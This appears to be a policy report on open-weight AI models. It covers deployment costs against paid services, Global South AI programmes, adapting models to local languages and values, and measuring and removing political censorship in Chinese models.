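Idle hardware can be the largest waste. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) estimates that one Nvidia L40S card, running a small Google model, could extract findings from 4,500 radiology reports an hour. A hospital producing 300,000 reports a year would need the card for only 67 hours a year. The study's cost formula is based on 4,000 hours of use a year, so the hospital's hardware cost per report would be 60 times the study's estimate unless it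 used the card for other work.

### When buying a server pays

Suppose a ministry with 2,000 staff buys four B200 chips to run GLM-5.2. At $40,000 per chip, the middle of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, the chips cost $160,000, or $40,000 a year over four years. Power and cooling add about $10,600 a year at Pegatron's rates. If the ministry also spends $60,000 a year on half an engineer's time, the total is about $110,000 a year.

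An average question might use 3,000 tokens of input, mostly retrieved documents, and 500 tokens of output. At Claude Opus 4.8's mid-2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that question would cost 2.75 cents. The server breaks even at $110,000 / $0.0275, or 4 million questions a year. To reach that total over 220 working days, each employee would have to ask about nine questions a day.

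| Alternative to the server | Cost per question | Questions per employee per day to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, at its September price | 5.5 cents | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.75 cents | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a 50% discount | 1.4 cents | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 through a paid service | 0.64 cents | 39 |

Actual use may be much lower. DINUM's *L'Assistant IA* reports just over half a million messages from 10,000 users in six months, or about two per user per week. At that rate, the server would need about 40,000 users to break even with Opus 4.8. For a ministry satisfied with GLM-5.2's quality, the last row of the table is the most relevant comparison. Renting the same model is cheaper than buying a server unless staff use it constantly, so the ministry's reason to buy should be control rather than savings.

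A server may also have too little capacity ever to break even. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that one continuously rented chip would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to be as cheap as a paid service charging $0.60 per million tokens, but it could process only about 288 million.

More optimistic estimates often assume a busy server. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) compared nine open models with six paid services. They found that small models on a $2,000 graphics card paid for themselves within about three months, and recommended them to firms using fewer than 10 million tokens a month. But they assumed the card would produce about 100 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the best of these models would take nearly three years to pay for itself compared with GPT-5, instead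 of just over two months. The estimates also leave out staff and maintenance costs.

Discounts move the break-even point further away. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) lists discounts for repeated text, batches of work and large contracts. At Pegatron, the discount on repeated text cut the Claude bill from about $77,000 to $8,785. A ministry whose staff keep asking about the same long documents could save in the same way.

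### What closed providers can offer instead

Closed providers can reply that a private cloud and a good contract give an institution most of what it wants. The contract can require the provider to keep data in the country, not train on it, and give notice before changing the model. The provider also handles the patches and buys the chips.

The Pentagon has largely accepted this argument. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the Pentagon later added two other closed models. More than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months, according to CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Prices are falling too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber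 defense* announced half-price usage and free licences for American governments at every level. The licences normally cost $15 per user per month.

A contract is weaker when a government intervenes. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites the US government's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it from government contracts. Grogan makes the familiar argument that governments are safer holding a model's weights themselves. The paper also claims that open models have reached the frontier, but Pegatron's repair rates give some reason to doubt this.

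An institution can use both open and closed models. Peng and colleagues estimated that using Claude for the largest 28% of Pegatron's code changes and GLM for the rest would have cost 26% less than using Claude alone, but would have raised the share of changes needing repairs from 49% to 65%. A ministry could instead divide work by confidentiality, keeping sensitive files on its own server and sending harder public tasks to a closed model. The local model would only have to be good enough for the confidential work, but the server would be idle more often.

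## Open models in the strategies of the Global South

Lower- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, loosely called the Global South, have less money for AI than European governments and fewer ways to respond if a supplier cuts them off. Many favour open models because these are cheap and adaptable and don't require a lasting commitment to either the United States or China.

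### Price, control and bargaining power

Suppose a country gives a million pupils an AI tutor, and each pupil uses 10,000 tokens a day on 200 days a year. At the average prices that American companies paid in 2026, the tokens would cost about $260,000 a year with open models and $1.4 million with closed ones. The difference could pay the salaries of many teachers in a poor country.

Open models also appeal to countries in the Global South because they offer more control. The Kenyan scholar Adhere Cavince, in an article summarized by China Daily, argues that developers in Nairobi, Lagos or Cairo can adapt Chinese open models to local languages, laws and conditions without paying Silicon Valley, and sees openness as an antidote to "digital colonialism". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for an "open, multi-aligned architecture"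 and fair access to localized tools and data infrastructure, according to the Henan government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Chinese state media and conference organizers prefer friendly speakers, but partners of the United States make a similar case. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios after the Fable cutoff that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners.

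The United States and China have both given these countries reason to hedge. Sharma points out that Washington capped the developing world's access to computing in January 2025 and dropped the rule by May. It never enforced the rule, but buyers learned how quickly the terms could change. They learned much the same from China's draft export controls of October 2026. A country that can run both American and Chinese models has a better negotiating position with each power.

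### Four programmes compared

India, Latin America, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates have all built open models, with very different resources.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Starting point | What others can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Computing, models and applications for a multilingual country | About $1.14 billion over five years | Sarvam AI's latest models, trained from scratch | Weights |
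| Latam-GPT | A shared model that knows Latin America's languages and history | About $550,000 for the first version | Meta's Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Weights, subject to Meta's terms |
| Nigeria's N-ATLaS | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English | Part of an AI effort that began with $3.5 million in seed funding | Meta's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Weights, subject to Meta's terms |
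| K2-Horizon, United Arab Emirates | General models that outsiders can study and rebuild | One of the world's largest state investors in AI | Trained from scratch | Weights, data and code |

India combines public computing with private model builders. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Used continuously, the chips would provide about 18 million chip-hours, three times what Switzerland used for the larger Apertus model. In February 2026 Sarvam unveiled models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and later published the weights. The government also supports Bhashini, a translation platform that makes public services available in Indian languages.

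A few months before Sarvam released its new models, Singh and Sengupta thought India was stronger on data, computing and local values than on control over models. They warned that it risked building "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes" because it had no coordinated way to manage updates, correct bias or check how models behaved once in use. Sarvam's release addresses India's weak control over models but not its lack of coordinated oversight.

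Latam-GPT had about a two-thousandth of the Indian mission's budget. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates the project with institutions across the region, and most of the initial money came from the centre itself and CAF, a regional development bank. The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud and planned to use a new supercomputer at Chile's University of Tarapacá for later ones. Although the project was meant to reduce dependence on the United States, its small budget left it little choice but to start with an American company's model and American cloud services.

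Nigeria's communications ministry and a local company, Awarri, released the language model N-ATLaS in September 2025. It is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, which is useful where data centres are scarce and connections unreliable. But N-ATLaS and Latam-GPT are based on Meta's Llama models, and Meta has since moved on to its Muse models, so the teams will need a different base model to stay current.

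The United Arab Emirates can afford to build its own model, K2-Horizon, which doesn't depend on anyone else's base model. But the government still buys from abroad and, according to Singh and Sengupta, has partnered with Microsoft on its plan to run an "AI-native" administration by 2027.

### What China offers

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web said China presents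 itself as speaking for countries "left behind in the AI race".

In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional blocs, and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. Xi encouraged open source but promised no chips or computing power, which most of these countries lack.

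The weather system could save lives if warnings reach people in time, but most of WAICO's benefits are still in the future. The October article in China Daily quotes Pakistan's envoy to the UN in Geneva, who hopes that WAICO will spread the benefits of technology. The article gives no example of a completed WAICO project.

China's most useful contribution so far is the models themselves, which its companies release largely for their own reasons. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, notes that Alibaba had kept its largest models closed since late 2025. Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and said it would publish the weights. Official encouragement may have helped, but so may competition from Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced three days earlier. Companies could also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. In DigiChina's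 *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes speculation that the rising cost of training will push Chinese companies towards closed models.

### What the United States offers

Through the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which American diplomats offer to foreign buyers from a "menu". Selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government financing. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups and renamed the programme "American SI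 Exports", for "Super Intelligence".

In September, Sharma described Washington's export programmes as "closer to paper than practice". The November selection is progress, but it does not guarantee sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, its total sales would be a weak measure of what it had achieved for poorer countries.

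IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that offering only data-centre-scale packages would exclude many developing countries, which need something smaller. From 30 November, companies could apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack, which may help these countries. IFP also wants the US government to promote American-run cloud services, partly because they create more "stickiness" than selling hardware alone. That is an advantage for the seller, but a government that wants to be able to stop using them would see it as a disadvantage.

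Chip rules favour American clouds as well. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau cites a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one. Brazilians can download K3 freely, but the rule makes it harder for them to own the machines that run it.

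Rich countries can get better terms. In November the United States agreed to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Few countries in the Global South could afford a deal on that scale.

The main difference between the two offers is that Chinese companies give away models that a country can keep, while the American programme mainly speeds up the sale of systems that a country must go on paying for. Axios quotes Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, who fears that cheap Chinese models and infrastructure could create a "Huawei model on steroids" that is incompatible with American technology. Sharma thinks that the best American response would be good open models with affordable computing and financing, and that almost nobody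 is offering this.

### Can open models let countries skip stages?

Open weights let a country skip one very expensive stage of AI development, the initial training of a large model. Supporters often compare AI with mobile phones, which let many African countries skip landlines. But mobile networks still needed masts, electricity and a great deal of money, which Ethiopia borrowed from China. AI needs these too, along with digital records, local data and people who can maintain the system. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were still offline, and a free model does not directly help them.

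There is better evidence that people use open models than that they benefit from them. Cavince writes that by mid-2026 Chinese open language models had passed 10 billion downloads and accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese share at 17.1% in the year to August 2025. Use of Chinese models has grown since then, but the two figures are not comparable because Longpre and colleagues also removed repeated downloads and counted every kind of model. Neither figure shows how many downloads came from poorer countries.

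Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. This suggests that price matters there. However, many probably use DeepSeek's free chatbot, so they save money but gain none of the control that comes from running the model themselves.

Some of the most impressive claims do not involve open models. The Belt and Road News Network, a Chinese state outlet, reports that a farming project in Mozambique used Chinese drones on 5,333 hectares and raised rice yields from about 2.3 tonnes per hectare to more than six. Better seed, irrigation or training could explain part of that increase.

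In 2025 OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health reported on an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though the study found no significant difference in how patients fared. The assistant used GPT-4o, a closed model. Today's open models could probably do the same job for less money, but the clinics also needed electronic records and managers who persuaded staff to pay attention to the warnings, and a better model can't make up for a country's lack of these.

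### Prestige models and practical use

Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, argued in 2024 that India should leave building large language models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on small models and useful applications. On this view, a national model has political appeal for ministers, but the same money and engineers could do more for connectivity, data or public services.

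The AI mission budget that India's cabinet approved in March 2024 gives critics some support. About 44% of the money was for computing, less than 2% for a dataset-sharing platform and 0.2% for work on safe and trusted AI. Poor data limits every model, including those India gets for free. Sarvam's first attempt at a large model also seemed to confirm the critics' fears. It was adapted from a model by France's Mistral and had just 23 downloads in the two days after its release in May 2025.

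The whole IndiaAI Mission costs about 16 cents per person per year, so cancelling it would not pay for universal internet access or decent clinics. Spending on Latam-GPT is even smaller. Skilled people are probably scarcer than money, since an engineer working on a national chatbot is not available to fix the health ministry's records.

Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the AI company Perplexity, replied to Nilekani that India needed to train its own models as well as build on those of other companies, because people who only do the latter never learn to train models. Sarvam's record fits his argument. Nine months after adapting Mistral's model, it presented two that it had trained from scratch. But experience was not the only reason for its progress, because the government had also given it access to thousands of chips. The skills Sarvam gained will benefit India only if its engineers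 stay in the country.

Learning to train a model doesn't have to be expensive. The Canadian project Gaggle trained its small search model in about 1,600 chip-hours, which would cost less than $5,000 at $3 an hour. A university in Lagos or La Paz could teach most of the same steps at that scale. The case for spending far more depends on whether a country needs a large model that it can't download. The strongest candidates are models for languages that foreign developers neglect. Much of the lasting value of that work is in the recordings and texts a team collects, because it can reuse them when a better base model appears.

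## Adapting open models to local languages and values

When foreign developers neglect a language, its speakers can train an open-weight model further in that language. They can also change the values the model expresses. Language is easier to adapt than values, because Yoruba speakers can usually agree on whether a sentence is good Yoruba but may disagree about how a model should answer a political question.

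### Why some languages cost more

A model needs a great deal of text to learn a language. For *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gathered as much text as they could in the 20 African languages with the most available, and found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa and 258 million of Yoruba. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on nearly 60,000 times as much text as the Yoruba collection. Text in languages with little available also tends to cover fewer subjects. Before any adaptation, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 averaged 58.7 on tests in Swahili, which it officially supports, and 32.2 in Hausa, which it doesn't.

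Tokenization makes this worse. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words that were common in the text its developer used to build it. The English sentence "All human beings are born free" usually takes six tokens, one per word. In Yoruba it is "Gbogbo ènìyàn ni a bí ní òmìnira". A tokenizer that knows few Yoruba words might split it like this:

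Gb · og · bo · è · n · ì · y · àn · ni · a · b · í · n · í · ò · m · ì · n · ira

That makes 19 tokens, a little over three times as many. This split is only an illustration, but the ratio is realistic. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) ran seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages and divided each language's token count by the English count. Câmara runs a company that develops language models and hopes to reduce this ratio, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so others can check the counts.

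| Language | GPT-4o's tokenizer | DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 2.97 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 4.49 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.69 |

Providers charge by the token, so costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens a language needs. The earlier estimates for giving a million pupils an AI tutor, $260,000 a year with open models and $1.4 million with closed ones, are for lessons in English. In Yoruba, the same lessons would cost about $1.2 million with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer and $4.4 million with GPT-4o's. Open models would still be cheaper, but closed models would cost about 3.8 times as much, down from 5.4 times in English. Needing more tokens also makes answers slower and reduces how much text the model can take in at once.

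*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali text needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school that runs one of these open models offline to avoid fees therefore needs more memory and computing power for a lesson in Bengali than for the same lesson in English.

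Text in some languages takes more tokens because developers build tokenizers from much less text in those languages. The gap is especially wide for some scripts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with an early OpenAI tokenizer. Splitting all text into bytes, the small units in which computers store it, would still leave a gap, as *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) points out. An Amharic letter, for example, takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

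### How to teach a model a language

The first step is to gather text. Yu and colleagues combined three public collections and limited each large language to about a billion tokens, so that Swahili would not crowd out Tswana. They repeated the smaller collections up to five times. They also used GPT-4.1, a closed American model, to translate 324 million tokens of web pages and mathematics problems for training the open African models.

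A team can then add tokens to the vocabulary. If it adds "òmìnira", the word takes one token instead of five. The model has no weights for the new token, so the team has to add some and train them. Câmara notes that changing the tokenizer means relearning the model's input layer, which may be why many projects keep the original one and accept using more tokens per word.

The next step is continued pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token as it did in its original training, but now mostly in the new languages. Yu and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens and up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. At the efficiency they report, 64 chips could do that in a little over a day, for less than $6,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The many trial runs needed to find a good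 recipe would cost extra.

Training on new text can make a model forget old skills. To limit this, Yu and colleagues mixed in about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, plus about two billion tokens of code and mathematics. When they trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on web text alone, its score on mathematics in African languages slipped from 24.1 to 23.8. When they added code, mathematics and translated text, it rose to 30.9. Some forgetting remained in English, where the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 68.1 to 60.6 and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 from 83.4 to 79.9.

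Another remedy is to blend the model's original weights with its new ones. If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 afterwards, a blend of 40% old and 60% new sets it to 0.26. Silverman reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that Thomson's developers first trained their model intensively and then blended it with the original. Chen and colleagues found that this approach worked better than training more gently from the start.

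After pre-training, a model can continue a Yoruba text but may not follow a request in Yoruba. For that it needs fine-tuning on instructions and good answers. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, relied mainly on this step because they could find only 13 million tokens of raw text in Wolof, the main common language of Senegal. They work for the French telecoms group Orange, which wants the models for customer service. Their 446,000 training examples came to 109 million tokens. Many were public English instructions they had translated with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 of the translated sentences at an average of 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof.

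Native speakers are also needed to evaluate the adapted model, because automatic scores can miss stilted or wrong language. Twelve Wolof speakers, all Orange employees, compared answers from five models without knowing which model wrote each answer. Based on their choices, the adapted 8-billion-parameter model had a 57% chance of winning a comparison, against 67% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for the same model before adaptation. It almost matched Gemini on the quality of the Wolof alone.

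### Do specialized models still win?

Both projects made large gains with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The scores in the table are not comparable between projects. On the Wolof scale, random answers would score 0 and the maximum is 100.

| Project | Training data | Measure | Before | After | A general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueLLM, 20 languages | About 25 billion tokens | Average of seven tests | 40.3 | 63.6 | 60.7 (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) |
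| Wolof | 109 million tokens | Understanding | 10 | 36 | 45 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Wolof | 109 million tokens | Writing | 0 | 31 | 35 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

AfriqueLLM beat an open model almost twice its size. The Wolof model came closer to Gemini than its size would suggest, and it wrote better Wolof than GPT-5, which scored 27. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded many of the written Wolof answers in these automatic tests, so the scores may be biased toward Google's models. Native speakers who checked 450 answers accepted 95% of Gemini's grades.

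However, general models keep improving. Yu and colleagues also compared two generations of a smaller Qwen model, and found that adaptation raised the older one's score by 23.4 points from 31.5, but the newer one's by only 11.1 points from 46.0. The closed models in the Wolof comparison date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the adapted models have probably fallen further behind the best closed services.

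Adaptation still makes sense where nobody else will do the work. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on 20 African languages, its average score in other African languages hardly changed, so training on related languages evidently doesn't help much by itself. Adding 30 more languages to the training raised its average in the new ones that had tests, such as Ewe and Twi, from 32.0 to 48.6, with no loss in the first 20.

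A specialized model can also run on local machines, which matters in Senegal because the law can restrict foreign cloud services. But the Wolof training harmed the ability to use software tools, which a customer-service model needs to look up accounts. The 14-billion-parameter model's score for using tools fell from 70 to 35, mainly because it tried to use them when it didn't need to.

### Training on people's preferences

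A model can produce good Wolof without reflecting the values of the people who speak it. Lecorvé and colleagues tried training a model on 233,804 pairs of better and worse answers, of which 98% were in English and none in Wolof. Such data can teach a model good behaviour in general, but not what people in Senegal prefer.

To do that, a team shows members of the community two answers to the same question and records which one they choose. A common method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the weights to lower this penalty:

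−ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The penalty falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The number β controls how far the model's probabilities may move from their starting values.

This method can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the model initially gives both equally often. The average penalty is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as B. With β at 0.2, the value used for Wolof, A becomes 7.6 times as likely, so the model would give it about 88% of the time.

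Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three ways in which a model could reflect disagreement instead. Take the question of whether a school should teach in the national language or a local one:

- **Several reasonable views.** The model sets out the main arguments on both sides. Someone still has to decide which views count as reasonable.
- **Steerable to one view.** The model answers from the standpoint of, say, a Māori-language school when a user or organization asks it to. This suits a community that wants its own version, but the same feature lets anyone steer the model towards prejudice.
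- **Matching the population.** If 60% of people favour the national language, the model favours it in 60% of its answers. This is useful for predicting a survey, but a parent who asks once gets an answer picked partly by chance.

For a public service, the first is usually the safest default on contested questions, but the second becomes more attractive when users have chosen the standpoint themselves.

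All three need data on how people differ, which ordinary preference data may hide. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If both answers in a comparison express the same values, a person who holds different values has no way to show it. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately varied answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries to create Meta's Community Alignment dataset. This dataset records disagreement much better, but a country is only a rough proxy for a community, and a national sample of Brazilians will contain very few Guarani speakers.

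### Community control of data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recognition system for te reo Māori from recordings contributed by the community. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku says the system is 92% accurate.

Te Hiku built its system with open-source software but did not publish the recordings. It regards itself as their guardian, not their owner, and its licence is meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori. Its staff feared that large companies would otherwise take the recordings and sell the language back to its speakers. When OpenAI published its Whisper speech model in 2022, they objected that OpenAI had trained it on Māori speech from the web without the community's consent.

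A community can benefit from other people's open models and still have good reason to keep its own data closed, because it can't take the data back after publishing it. The downside is that outsiders who would use the recordings well, including Māori researchers elsewhere, have to ask for access.

Orange published its Wolof models and some of the training data for non-commercial use only. A start-up in Dakar can therefore study the models but can't sell a product built on them, while Orange plans to use them for several million customers. The 23 million people who speak Wolof have no formal say in how Orange licenses or uses the models.

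### Political censorship in Chinese models

Many adaptation projects start from Chinese models, which reflect some of the Chinese government's values. China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the required registration, according to the think tank CEIAS.

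The fullest measurement is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time (about 36% for DeepSeek), while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

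The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright but often left out or reframed sensitive material. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals. A civil servant who asks a model to summarize a report might never know that it left out a paragraph about protests.

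The effect also depends on the language. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that this earlier Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The bias is therefore less of a concern for a ministry in Peru than for a Chinese-language newspaper in Malaysia. Using an American base model would only partly solve the newspaper's problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from censored or state-run media.

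### How well retraining removes it

Chen and colleagues built Thomson by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which scored 51.5 on their test of political neutrality. They first trained it to follow a written set of principles, which produced an intermediate model, Snowdon, that scored 85.3. After the rest of the training, Thomson scored 97.3. Kimi K3, which they did not retrain, scored 33.5.

The side effects on safety depend on the test. In one, Snowdon refused unsafe requests only 0.8 percentage points less often than Qwen. In another, which used adversarial prompts, Snowdon scored 78.8 for safety, down from Qwen's 95.9. Thomson recovered most of that loss, scoring 93.4.

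Distilling a Chinese model may also remove its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by the company CTGT. A DeepSeek model generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region. A model that CTGT had distilled from it generated the answer that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But CTGT, which sells distilled models, tested only one pair of models. Earlier research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 passed to models distilled from it. The subjects covered in the training answers may explain the difference, but neither result establishes this.

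Good results on the tested topics don't prove that the bias is gone from other topics. CTGT used 152 pairs of questions, and even a perfect score on 152 questions would show with 95% confidence only that a model fails on less than about 2% of similar questions. It would reveal little about subjects the test left out, such as a Chinese-financed dam in the user's own country. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found that models altered to stop refusing questions still had a political bias about Taiwan, and that their answers changed with the Chinese script used.

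Research on American politics suggests why a bias might return. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that made its answers politically neutral. The internal patterns that distinguish one party's views from the other's remained after the training, which had only disconnected them from the answers. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might reconnect them. A careful buyer would keep some whole topics out of the retraining and use them only for testing. It would run these tests in every language its staff use and repeat them after each change to the model.

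### Who speaks for a community?

The Uyghur example also shows why anyone who wants a model to reflect local values must specify whose values. The Chinese government represents China in international law, and its rules treat much of what Uyghur exiles say as separatism. A model adapted to the government's preferences would deny or excuse the detentions. A model that matched the views of China's population might do little better, because Uyghurs are less than 1% of the population and censorship limits what everyone else knows about them.

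Part of the answer is that preferences shouldn't settle questions of fact. Whether the state detained people is a matter of evidence, however many people would prefer a different answer. The three kinds of pluralism make sense for questions on which informed people can reasonably disagree, such as how much autonomy a region should have.

Another approach is to set limits that no government or majority can override. The principles behind Snowdon come from the Public AI Constitution. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab describes this constitution as based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and open to contribution and debate. The declaration has wider consent than a company's own rules, since the United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1948. But a company and a university decided how to apply it to a model, and no public body appointed them.

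The people who write the tests can also take sides. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, argues that the wording of common questions about Taiwan's status favours one position in Taiwan's domestic debate. Ko has a stake in that debate, and proposes Taiwan's constitution as the standard for factual questions, which Beijing would reject.

Minorities have internal disagreements too. Te Hiku has a stronger claim than OpenAI to speak for Māori speakers, because the speakers gave it their recordings knowing what the recordings were for, but it still can't speak for every tribe or dialect. An organization's claim to represent a community is more credible when the community's members can choose or replace its decision-makers, and when a group that disagrees can withdraw its data and build something else.

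Open weights make that last option much more realistic. Uyghurs abroad could fine-tune a Chinese model on their own language and history without asking Beijing or the developer. But Uyghurs in Xinjiang would still depend on government-approved services.
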